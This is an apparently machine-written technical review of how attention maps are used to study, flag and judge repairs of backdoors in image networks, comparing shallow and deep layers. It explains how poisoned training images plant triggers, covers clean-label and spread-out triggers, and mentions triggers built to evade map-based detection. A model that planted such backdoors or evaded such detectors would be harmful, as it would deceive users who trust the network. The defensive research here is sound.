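# Attention maps as a test for backdoors in image networks: what shallow and deep layers show

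## Backdoors, network layers and the three kinds of map

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that the network learned in training. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in a picture, the network gives an answer that an attacker chose beforehand, the target label. On all other pictures it behaves normally, so testing it on ordinary images does not expose the rule, and researchers have looked for signs of it inside the network instead. A popular method is to draw a map over the image for each layer of the network, with bright areas marking the places that matter to that layer by some measure. If the map is bright over the trigger, researchers tend to conclude that the trigger controls the network's answer. If that area dims after the network has been treated to remove the backdoor, they tend to conclude that the treatment worked. Most papers call these pictures attention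 maps, but the name covers at least three different calculations, which can give conflicting results for the same picture.

### Planting a backdoor

The standard form of the attack comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). The paper considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test images the user kept back. An attacker who supplies the network wants it to classify clean images about as accurately as a network without a backdoor would, and to output the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present. In the paper's road-sign example, the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Adding a second network that detects only the sticker would make this easy, but the user fixes the architecture, so one set of weights must both classify clean images and detect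 the trigger.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, planted a backdoor that serves well as a running example. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They overwrote the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images with a 3 by 3 checkerboard of mid-grey and white, which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. They labelled all 5,000 of these images 0, whatever they showed, and trained a network on these and the remaining clean images.

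These doctored images are enough to plant the backdoor. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) explain in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, training minimises a single sum of errors in which the doctored images count like any others. A frog and a lorry labelled 0 look unlike the real members of class 0, but both carry the checkerboard, so the easiest way to fit them is to learn that the checkerboard means class 0. The network is more likely to learn this than the figure of 10% suggests. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so roughly half of the images labelled 0 carry the checkerboard. Guo and colleagues call this share the class poisoning ratio, as distinct from the overall poisoning ratio of 10%.

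The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target label. Guo and colleagues count only images from the other classes. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to class 0, so if these were included, a clean network that ignored the checkerboard would score about 10%. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the network classifies correctly. The network that Li and colleagues trained had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.65%.

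It is hard to say whether an accuracy of 85.65% would satisfy the suspicious user. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reports about 91% for a clean network of the same design, but the gap may come from a different training recipe as much as from the backdoor. The only fair comparison is with a clean network trained in exactly the same way. When Gu and colleagues tested their road-sign backdoors, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

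An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the labels. In a clean-label attack, every image has its correct label, and the attacker adds the trigger only to images from the target class. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of attack, with a similar 3 by 3 grid on 8% of the images. They distorted those images with adversarial noise (small changes computed to mislead a classifier), which makes the object harder to learn from, so the network relies more on the grid. The ASR was 99.21%.

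The checkerboard is a patch trigger, which occupies a small area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A spread-out trigger faintly covers the whole image. Li and colleagues tried a random pattern mixed into the image at a strength of 0.2, a sine wave, and a reflection like one from a window pane, all with an ASR above 95%. A trigger can also be a geometric transformation of the image rather than an added pattern, as in the WaNet attack, which *Revocable Backdoor for Deep Model Trading* (2024) describes briefly. Recent papers group triggers in slightly different ways. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats patches and blended patterns as the two dominant families, while *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) adds dynamic triggers, which change from one image to the next.

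Attention maps are read differently depending on whether the trigger has a specific location in the image. If it is a nine-pixel patch, one can measure how much of a map's brightness falls on those pixels. This measure is useless for a trigger that covers the whole image, because the share is 100% for every map. A map can still reveal a spread-out trigger, but only through something other than a bright spot.

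### What a layer computes

A network turns an image into an answer through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Layers near the input are called shallow, and layers near the output are called deep. The meaning of a position in a layer depends on the layer's depth and the type of network.

In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel, which is a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter matches the input. Li and colleagues used WRN-16-1, a small convolutional network from the family that Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) introduced in *Wide Residual Networks*. It has three groups of layers. The first works on a 32 by 32 grid with 16 channels, the second on a 16 by 16 grid with 32, and the third on an 8 by 8 grid with 64. The network then averages each channel over the whole grid and computes the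 class scores from the 64 averages. Deeper groups therefore keep less detail about where things are but have more channels to describe what they are, and the final averaging discards location altogether.

The receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given position, grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives general formulas for its size. Counting the filters and the halvings of the grid in WRN-16-1 gives 11 by 11 pixels at the end of the first group, 25 by 25 at the end of the second and 53 by 53 at the end of the third, which is larger than the image. These are upper limits, since according to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a pixel's influence falls off roughly as a bell curve away from the centre, and only a fraction of the field has real influence. The bottom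 right cell of the 8 by 8 grid therefore still corresponds loosely to the bottom right of the image. Each cell covers at least 4 by 4 pixels, so the entire checkerboard is smaller than one cell.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. These patches are unrelated to patch triggers. With patches of that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The network also adds a CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the image but gathers information from the other tokens. The network computes its prediction from the final state of this token.

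Each layer then applies self-attention, followed by a small network. In self-attention, the layer computes a set of weights over all the tokens for each token. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' contents. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Karayalçin and colleagues describe attention as moving information between tokens, while the small network processes each token on its own.

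Each step adds its result to what the token already held instead of overwriting it. Karayalçin and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) traced the persistence of spatial information in these networks to such additions, which keep a token tied to its own patch of the image even in deep layers. The number of tokens also stays the same throughout, so the grid does not shrink. Because self-attention can connect any two patches from the first layer on, "shallow" does not mean "local" as it does in a convolutional network.

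### Three calculations under one name

The activation map is the simplest of the three. To compute it, one takes the values of all the channels at each position in a layer, usually squares them, and adds them up. The map shows where the layer is strongly active, without reference to any class. Zagoruyko and Komodakis developed it to train a small network to imitate a larger one, and they explicitly assumed that a strongly active neuron is important for the image at hand. Li and colleagues later applied the map to backdoors.

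*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a map that shows only the places in an image that raise the score of a chosen class. To make it, one computes how much the score would change if each channel became slightly stronger, averages this over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. A triggered image of a frog likewise has one Grad-CAM map for the target label and another for "frog", and a paper that prints only one of them leaves out which places raise the other score. Gradient maps that show how sensitive the score is to each pixel are sharper, but Selvaraju and colleagues found them nearly identical for different classes.

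Self-attention maps exist only for networks with self-attention, such as transformers. Huang and colleagues take the CLS token's attention weights for the patches and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives one map per head and layer, or 144 maps per image for the Base model. Each map shows from which patches a head brings information into the CLS token at that layer. Unlike the other two kinds of map, this one consists of numbers that the network uses to compute its answer, though they are only part of that computation.

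The first two maps can disagree. Suppose a layer has two channels. The first is 5 over the trigger and 0 over the frog's head, and the second is 0 over the trigger and 1 over the head. An activation map that uses squares gives 25 to the trigger and 1 to the head, so the trigger is much brighter. Now suppose the score of the chosen class rises with the second channel and doesn't depend on the first. Grad-CAM then highlights only the head. Both maps are correct, because the layer responds to the trigger but that response doesn't affect the class's score. A repair could produce this pair of maps if it left this layer unchanged and altered the later layers so that they no longer use the first channel.

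Self-attention maps can differ from the other two kinds because they show how much a head drew on each patch's token, which may have held little that affects the answer. By the middle of the network, a patch's token may also hold information from elsewhere, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. Conversely, if the CLS token took in the trigger at a shallow layer, the residual stream can carry that information to the output even though every deeper map shows little attention to the trigger. Huang and colleagues write of a trigger "hijacking" attention in a transformer, while Li and colleagues write of a convolutional network's attention to the trigger. These claims concern different quantities, so evidence for one is at most a hint about the other.

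### Three jobs for the maps

Researchers use the maps for three purposes, and a map that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of an attention map is to show how a known backdoor works. The researcher already knows where the trigger is and looks at how the network responds to it from layer to layer. Even for this, a single map that highlights the trigger is weak evidence. A black-and-white checkerboard trigger, for example, has sharp edges, which activate the shallow layers of almost any convolutional network, backdoored or clean. Before attributing the activity to the backdoor, the researcher has to compare maps of the same image with and without the trigger, and maps from the backdoored network and a clean one. To claim that the activity causes the wrong answer, the researcher also has to change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

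Flagging is a different matter, because the defender does not know the trigger and may not know whether there is one. The method of Huang and colleagues, for example, has to classify each incoming image from its self-attention maps alone, using thresholds set on a few dozen clean images from an unrelated collection. Such a detector should be judged by its error rate over many images, including clean ones that contain a small, striking object. If one image in a thousand carries a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images raises about ten false alarms for every real one. Flagging a backdoored network before anyone has used the trigger is harder still, because the defender has no triggered image to map. In both cases, an attacker who knows the method can try to design a trigger that leaves the maps looking ordinary.

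Li and colleagues proposed the third use, in which attention maps serve as an intuitive way to judge a repair. A repair is any treatment that aims to remove the backdoor and keep the clean accuracy, such as further training on a small set of clean images. But anyone who can draw the map of a triggered image has the trigger, and can measure the ASR before and after the repair. The map is useful only if it adds something to that measurement, such as a warning that the backdoor is dormant and could return. Before-and-after pictures of a successful repair cannot establish this. That would require testing a range of repairs, including failed and partly successful ones, and showing that a map score follows the ASR across all of them or predicts which repaired networks will have their backdoor return.

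## Computing a map at each layer and measuring its focus

To compare shallow and deep layers, a researcher picks a few layers, computes a map at each, puts the maps on a common scale and reduces each map to a number that measures its focus. Every step involves choices, and some of them can make a trigger that would look bright in the map look dim, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Choosing the layers

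In a convolutional network, researchers usually compute a map at the end of each group of layers that share a grid size. WRN-16-1, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis named for its 16 convolutional layers and width factor of 1, has three such groups. Li and colleagues computed a map at the end of each, which gives a CIFAR-10 image three maps, with grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8.

The map also depends on where the values are measured. Each block in this network adds its result to its input, and the next block begins by rescaling the sum and setting negative values to zero. The values at the end of a group can therefore be negative, and a map computed there differs from one computed a step later, so two papers could report different maps for "group 3" because they measured at different points.

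The grid of a standard vision transformer never shrinks, so there are no such obvious places, and a researcher can simply compute maps at every layer. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, let the data choose instead. They studied multimodal models, which answer written questions about images. For each layer, they measured how spread out the attention was on every training image, fitted two bell curves to the results, and kept the layer if the curves were far enough apart:

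```
separation = |μ1 − μ2| / √(σ1² + σ2²)
```

Here μ1 and μ2 are the centres of the two curves, and σ1 and σ2 are their widths. At some layers, the triggered images formed a separate group with unusually concentrated attention. Choosing layers by the gap between the curves is a sensible way to find those that respond to a trigger, but the collection must contain enough triggered images to form a group. The gap at the chosen layers is also larger than at a typical layer, because they were selected for it.

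### Activation maps and the choice of power

Write A_i(u) for the value of channel i at position u, and C for the number of channels. Zagoruyko and Komodakis defined the sum, the sum of powers and the maximum below, and Li and colleagues added the mean:

```
sum of absolute values:   F(u)   = |A_1(u)| + |A_2(u)| + … + |A_C(u)|
sum of powers (p > 1):    F_p(u) = |A_1(u)|^p + |A_2(u)|^p + … + |A_C(u)|^p
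mean of powers:           F_p(u) / C
maximum of powers:        the largest of |A_1(u)|^p, …, |A_C(u)|^p
```

The power p determines whether a few strong channels count for more than many weak ones. Suppose a layer has four channels, with values 1, 1, 1, 1 at a position on the frog and 3, 0, 0, 0 at a position on the trigger. The plain sum is 4 for the frog and 3 for the trigger, so the frog is brighter. Squaring the values first gives 4 for the frog and 9 for the trigger, so the trigger is brighter. The order flips at a power of about 1.26, and at a power of 4 the sums are 81 for the trigger and 4 for the frog. If the trigger weakly excited all four channels and the frog strongly excited one, squaring would make the trigger dimmer than the frog.

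No property of the network determines which power is right. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that as the power rises, details of an object's shape disappear from the map, leaving the parts with the strongest activity, such as the face of a wolf. Squares are a reasonable choice if the trigger strongly excites a few channels, but that is an assumption about how the backdoor works. A result that holds for both plain sums and squares is more convincing than one that holds only for squares.

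Choosing a sum or a mean matters little, because dividing by C rescales the whole map and leaves its pattern unchanged. Li and colleagues compared the operators inside their repair method, which trains the backdoored network to match the maps of a fine-tuned copy. After five passes over the clean images, the ASR was 6.89% with the plain sum, 12.28% with the plain mean, 4.21% with the sum of squares and 4.60% with the mean of squares. They concluded that the sum of squares worked best overall. But their method normalises every map before comparing it, which cancels the division by C, so the plain sum and the plain mean should have given the same result. The gap of more than five points between them presumably comes from chance differences between training runs, and it is larger than the gap between the plain sum and the sum of squares.

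Using the mean rather than the sum does matter when comparing raw maps from different layers. In WRN-16-1, a sum would tend to make the deepest map brightest just because it adds up more channels. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured distances between a network's own maps at different depths, and used the mean of squares to compute each map.

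### Grad-CAM at a chosen layer

To compute a Grad-CAM map, one first chooses a class and takes its score y, before the step that turns scores into probabilities. With Z for the number of positions in the layer, Selvaraju and colleagues define the map G as follows:

```
weight of channel k:   w_k  = (1/Z) × sum over all positions u of ∂y/∂A_k(u)
map:                   G(u) = max(0, w_1 A_1(u) + w_2 A_2(u) + … + w_C A_C(u))
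```

The term ∂y/∂A_k(u) is the rate at which the score changes when channel k becomes slightly stronger at position u. The formula works at any convolutional layer, but its meaning depends on the layer's depth.

Grad-CAM is most exact at the deepest layer of a network like WRN-16-1, where the class scores are weighted sums of the channel averages, so each channel has the same effect on a score at every position. Without the step that removes negative values, the map's values add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so the map divides the score among its 64 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that in such networks Grad-CAM gives the same map as an older method, class activation mapping, up to a constant factor.

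In a shallower layer, a channel's effect varies from place to place, and averaging hides this variation. Suppose a channel in the 32 by 32 grid raises the target score at a rate of 1 at the nine trigger positions and has no effect elsewhere. Its weight is 9/1,024, or about 0.009, and the formula applies that weight everywhere. If the frog's outline activates this channel as strongly as the checkerboard does, the two will be equally bright on the map, although the outline contributes nothing to the target score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps get worse at locating objects in shallower layers, which they attributed to the small receptive fields there. A shallow Grad-CAM map that fails to single out the trigger is therefore weak evidence that the trigger has no effect.

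Removing the negative values helps to locate ordinary objects but can hide the effect of a backdoor trigger. When Selvaraju and colleagues left the step out, the error rate in an ImageNet localisation test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, a trigger that lowers the score for "frog" has a negative value on the map for "frog", which the formula sets to zero, the same value that an irrelevant patch of grass would have. A researcher who wants to know whether the trigger suppresses the correct answer should keep the negative values.

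### Self-attention maps and attention rollout

In each attention head, the CLS token has a query and every token has a key. Both are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the tokens' contents. With q for the CLS token's query and k_j for the key of patch j, the weight that the CLS token gives to that patch is:

```
a(j) = exp(q · k_j / √d) / (sum over all tokens m of exp(q · k_m / √d))
```

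The product q · k_j is large when the query and the key match, and the rest of the formula turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Some descriptions omit the conversion to weights. For example, the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) defines the map as the bare products averaged over the heads. Bare products can be negative, so they can't represent portions of a total.

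Averaging over heads can also hide a trigger. Suppose that one of 12 heads puts 60% of its weight on a trigger that fills a single patch, while the other 11 spread theirs evenly over 196 patches. The average weight on the trigger is about 5.5%, which is still far more than the even share of 0.5%, but the average doesn't show that almost all of that weight comes from one head. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, looked at the heads of the last layer separately. Some methods for flagging triggered images are also based on scores that compare individual heads.

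Caron and colleagues used a method called DINO to train networks without labels. The self-attention maps of these networks outline objects fairly well, and better than those of ordinary classifiers. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the bright region left after thresholding the maps had a 45.9% overlap with the object's true outline for a DINO network, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels. Attention that misses the object is common in clean classifiers, so it is not a sign of a backdoor.

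Bright spots on empty background can also have causes other than a backdoor. Some vision transformers produce tokens with unusually large values in areas with little detail, and these show up as artefacts in the attention maps. *DINO-QPM* (2026) cites Darcet and colleagues' explanation that the network uses these tokens to store information about the whole image. They proposed adding spare "register" tokens to hold this information and discarding them afterwards. The artefacts can appear in the same places as a trigger, such as the corner of a plain sky.

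A self-attention map covers one layer only, and by that layer the tokens have already exchanged information. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer l, one averages the attention weights over the heads and arranges them in a square table W_l, with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it. Then:

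```
B_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I
R_l = B_l × B_(l−1) × … × B_1
```

I is the identity matrix, in which each token draws only on itself. It represents the residual stream, which carries each token's earlier contents forward. The matrix multiplication adds up all the routes information could have taken from one token to another. The map is the CLS token's row of R_l, excluding its entry for itself.

Rollout can differ from a single layer's map, as an example with three tokens shows (CLS, a patch with the trigger and a patch with the frog). In layer 1, CLS draws only on the trigger patch, and the frog patch draws only on itself. In layer 2, CLS draws only on the frog patch, so that layer's self-attention map gives the trigger no weight. In rollout, CLS is half itself and half trigger after layer 1. Layer 2 averages that with the frog patch, which gives a quarter CLS, a quarter trigger and half frog.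 Rollout thus registers a trigger that CLS took in early and carried along. But because a rollout map at layer 12 reflects all the layers up to that point, a bright trigger there doesn't show that layer 12 attends to it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with raw attention and with rollout. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, with 0.69 against 0.32. For a larger language model that classifies film reviews, they instead compared both methods with the sensitivity of the output to each word. Both did badly in the last layer, with 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Because both models process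 text, these results don't show how well rollout works on images.

The halves in the formula are a convention, since a real layer may add much more or much less to a token than the token already held. Rollout also leaves out the small network in each layer and how much of each token's content the head passes on. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a summary of the attention weights, not of what happens to the tokens' contents. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout, unlike Grad-CAM, does not depend on a class. A trigger that is bright on a rollout map could therefore have raised the target score, lowered it or left it unchanged.

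### Normalising and enlarging

Raw values vary with the layer, the network and the image, so most comparisons need a common scale. Dividing a map by its total makes the cells add up to 1. Dividing it by the square root of the sum of its squared values (L2 normalisation) gives it a fixed length, which is useful for measuring distances between maps. For drawing, each map can be stretched so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1 (min-max normalisation).

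All three discard the overall strength of the map. If a repair cut every value in a layer to a tenth, the normalised maps before and after would be identical. Min-max normalisation can also mislead by stretching tiny differences in a nearly flat map into a vivid pattern. Before-and-after pictures should therefore share one colour scale or be shown with their raw maxima.

Laying an 8 by 8 map over a 32 by 32 image requires enlarging the map. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. The enlarged map looks smooth and detailed, but it contains only 64 measurements, and the outline of a bright spot comes mostly from the blending.

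### Scoring the focus

The trigger share is the most direct score for a patch trigger. It is the fraction of the map's total that lies inside the trigger's area:

```
trigger share = (sum of the map inside the trigger) / (sum of the whole map)
```

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this calculation for boxes around ordinary objects. An older test, the pointing game, checks only whether the brightest point falls on the object.

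A trigger share is informative only when compared with the share in a completely flat map, which equals the trigger's portion of the grid. A 3 by 3 trigger flush in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image covers 9 of the 1,024 cells in the first group's grid, or 0.9%. It touches 4 of 256 cells in the second group and lies within 1 of 64 in the third, which is 1.6% in both cases. If the third group's trigger cell has the value 9 and the other 63 cells have the value 1, the trigger share is 9/72, or 12.5%, eight times the trigger's portion of the grid.

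The baseline depends on where the trigger sits. If the attacker moved the checkerboard two pixels up and two to the left, it would straddle four cells of the 8 by 8 grid, and a flat map would have a share of 6.25%. Receptive fields overlap so much in deep layers that some activity caused by the trigger may appear in neighbouring cells, so it is worth computing the share again with a margin of one cell around the trigger.

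The earlier choices affect this score too. If the 9 in the example were the square of a single channel value of 3, plain sums would give a share of 3/66, or 4.5%. Enlarging the map to 32 by 32 pixels also lowers the share, because the checkerboard fills only 9 of the 16 pixels in its cell. Copying each cell's value to its pixels reduces the share from 12.5% to 7.0%, which is still eight times the trigger's share of the image area. Bilinear interpolation in its usual form reduces it to 6.5%.

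Min-max normalisation distorts the trigger's share much more. It turns the 63 ones into zeros and the 9 into a one, which raises the share from 12.5% to 100%. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applies min-max normalisation before computing the share of a map inside an object's box. This makes little difference to most Grad-CAM maps, which already contain zeros, but it can change the conclusion for an activation map. Shares from different papers are also hard to compare. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its maps' total fell inside the objects' boxes, while *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* measured 51.14% for the same method on 1,000 ImageNet images.

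Overlap is a stricter score because it also falls when the bright region is too large. It is the area shared by the bright region and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover together, where a cell counts as bright if its value is above a chosen threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the maximum when they located objects. In the example this is 1.35, so only the corner cell is bright and the overlap on the grid is 100%. If the corner cell had the value 6 instead of 9, the threshold would be 0.9, every cell would be bright, and the overlap would fall to 1.6%. The trigger share would fall only from 12.5% to 8.7%.

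Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used overlap to test seven kinds of map on networks with square triggers. They ran an edge detector over each map, drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges, and compared it with the trigger. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the average overlap with a trigger in the corner was 0.16 when the trigger measured 20 by 20 pixels, 0.59 at 40 by 40 and 0.74 at 60 by 60. Part of this rise comes from the map's coarse resolution. The network's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, so at the usual image size of 224 pixels each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A rectangle that matches one cell and contains the whole 20 by 20 trigger has an overlap of 0.39.

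Lin and colleagues therefore added the recovering rate. They replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the original image and measured how often the network returned to the correct label. For the 20 by 20 trigger on ResNet-50, the rate was 1.00, so the rectangle had covered the trigger but was too large. On VGG-16, a 40 by 40 trigger in the corner had almost the same overlap, 0.17, but a recovering rate of only 0.13, so the rectangle had mostly missed the pixels that caused the wrong label. The recovering rate can also mislead, because a rectangle around the entire image would restore every picture.

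Entropy needs no knowledge of where the trigger is. It measures how evenly the map is spread. If a(j) is the portion of the total in cell j, then:

```
entropy = −(sum over all cells j of a(j) × log a(j))
```

Entropy is highest for a flat map, where it equals log N for N cells. With natural logarithms, this maximum is 6.93 for the 32 by 32 grid and 4.16 for the 8 by 8 grid, so one should divide each entropy by log N before comparing layers. Rong and colleagues computed the entropy of a multimodal model's attention over 576 image tokens as it begins its answer, and found that this entropy tended to be much lower on triggered images at some layers.

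However, a moderately bright trigger hardly changes the entropy. In the example, giving one cell 12.5% of the total lowers the entropy from 4.16 to 4.00, while giving it 90% would lower it to 0.74. Low entropy also doesn't prove that there is a trigger, because a map focused on a small bird in an empty sky would have low entropy too.

The distance between two maps is the most general of these scores. One normalises both maps to the same length, subtracts one from the other cell by cell, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

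```
distance = ‖ M1/‖M1‖ − M2/‖M2‖ ‖,   where ‖M‖ = √(sum of the squares of M's cells)
```

For maps without negative values, the distance runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1.41 for patterns with no bright cell in common. If M1 is the map of a clean image and M2 the map of the same image with the trigger, the distance measures how far the trigger changed the pattern. It also works for spread-out triggers, but it doesn't show where the change happened. Li and colleagues based the training objective of their repair on the same distance.

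The following table shows the four scores for three invented 8 by 8 maps. In the flat map, every cell is 1. Each of the other two has one cell of 9, which is on the trigger in one map and somewhere else in the other.

| Score | Flat map | Bright cell on the trigger | Bright cell elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger share | 1.6% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Overlap (threshold at 15% of the maximum) | 1.6% | 100% | 0% |
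| Entropy | 4.16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Distance from the flat map | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Entropy and distance can't distinguish the last two maps. For a patch trigger in a known place, the trigger share is the safest default measure, provided one states the power, grid and baseline. For a spread-out trigger, only entropy and distance are useful.

### The four-way comparison

A flat map is only a rough baseline, because real maps are uneven even without a trigger. Mapping the same image with and without the trigger, in both the backdoored network and a clean one, gives a better baseline.

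Suppose that the trigger share in a shallow layer rises from 1% to 7% when the researcher adds the trigger to images for the backdoored network. That looks impressive until the clean network is found to rise from 1% to 6% on the same images. Five of the six points then come from the patch being conspicuous, and only one point is left for the backdoor to explain. The calculation is:

```
effect of the backdoor = (rise in the backdoored network) − (rise in the clean network)
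```

Even that one point could be chance, since two clean networks with different random starting weights will also have different maps. Comparing several networks of each kind and averaging over many images would show how large such differences are. Another useful control is to show the backdoored network a different patch of the same size and contrast. If this patch brightens the map as much as the trigger but leaves the network's answer unchanged, the brightness doesn't explain the attack.

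Grad-CAM doubles the number of maps, because each combination needs one for the true label and one for the target label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) made this full comparison in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on German traffic signs in 43 classes, with a small square as the trigger. The backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 96.91% and an ASR of 81.61%. They tested the original trigger, a synthetic trigger found by searching for a pattern that pushes images towards the target label, and both together. All the maps come from the last convolutional layer.

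| Network and image | Map for the true label | Map for the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network, clean image | Highlights one area | Highlights a different area |
| Clean network, triggered image | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Backdoored network, clean image | Little response | Little response |
| Backdoored network, triggered image | Highlights a different area from the target-label map | Highlights the trigger |

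The triggered images showed the same pattern with the original trigger, the synthetic one and both. The clean network's map for the target label hardly changed when the trigger appeared, so the square's visibility alone can't explain the last cell, where the backdoored network's map focused on the square.

One cell of the table is puzzling because the backdoored network's maps for clean images showed little response even for the true label. The network classified almost 97% of clean images correctly, so it must have used something in them. The colour scale or the removal of negative values may be responsible. Whatever the reason, a dark Grad-CAM map evidently does not mean that the network made no use of the image. The comparison also covers only one depth and relies on judging pictures by eye, with no trigger share or other score. The attack failed on nearly a fifth of triggered images,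 and mapping these failures separately would have shown whether the trigger was bright in them too.

For each image, Xu and colleagues summarised the activations in the backdoored network's last convolutional layer by the sum of absolute values, the square root of the sum of squares, and the largest value. All three measures reached higher maxima when the trigger was present, and the largest value rose most. This fits a trigger that excites a few channels very strongly, like the values 3, 0, 0, 0 in the earlier example, and gives some support to using squares. But they described this analysis only for the backdoored network, so it does not show how much of the rise would also occur in a clean network.

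Comparisons within a single network are common. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), for instance, compares the attention maps of clean and triggered images at each layer of a vision transformer. On its own, such a comparison fills two of the four cells and can't distinguish a backdoor from a conspicuous patch. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) fills all four for BERT, a text model, on the task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. In the clean models, trigger words received about as much attention as other words. In the backdoored models, attention concentrated on the trigger words when they were present and looked normal when they were not. These results are averages over a small set of attention heads, and an average over all the heads could show a much weaker effect.

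## What shallow and deep layers show in convolutional networks

The claim that a trigger captures a convolutional network at every depth rests on very few maps. Li and colleagues drew activation maps at three depths of WRN-16-1. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM maps at two depths of a chest X-ray network. Two other studies cover more architectures, but their Grad-CAM maps all come from the last convolutional layer. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) compared the maps of four backdoored networks with those of clean ones, and Lin and colleagues measured how much their maps overlap with the trigger.

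| Study | Networks | Images and trigger | Maps | Triggered images | Clean network mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | CIFAR-10; 3 by 3 pattern, bottom right | Activation maps after each of the three groups | 2, one per attack | No |
| Nwadike and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays; small black square, centre | Grad-CAM at layer 207 of 287 and at the last convolutional layer | 1, at three stages of training | No |
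| Abad and colleagues | GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, VGG-19, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, enlarged; black square, top left | Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 1 per network | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | VGG-16, ResNet-50, AlexNet | ImageNet photographs; squares and other patches | Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 100 test images | No |

### Maps at more than one depth

Li and colleagues used squared activations to map one image with the checkerboard trigger and one from the clean-label attack. Before any repair of the backdoored network, the maps from all three layer groups were bright over the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. Li and colleagues described the maps as completely biased towards that region and concluded that the trigger can easily mislead the network. "Completely" describes how the maps look, since they did not report what share of the activation fell on the trigger. They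 also did not describe maps of the same images without the trigger.

For the checkerboard image, Li and colleagues also printed the 64 channels of the third group separately and circled the places that the trigger had activated. These places appeared in different channels. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the activation map gathers this scattered response into one place, but this also means the map can look more sharply focused than most of the channels it combines.

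In their X-ray study, Nwadike and colleagues found a difference between shallow and deep layers. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases and added a black square to 40% of the training images. The backdoor worked almost perfectly with a 3 by 3 square. At the best point in training, 99.8% of images with the square but without the target disease scored above 0.9 for that disease.

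They then drew Grad-CAM maps for a single X-ray after 1, 4 and 12 passes over the training data. At the last convolutional layer, the clean image's map centred on the lungs, and the triggered image's map shifted towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. At layer 207, the bright area fitted the trigger more closely, especially after 1 and 4 passes. The clean image's map at this layer also had some stray bright spots.

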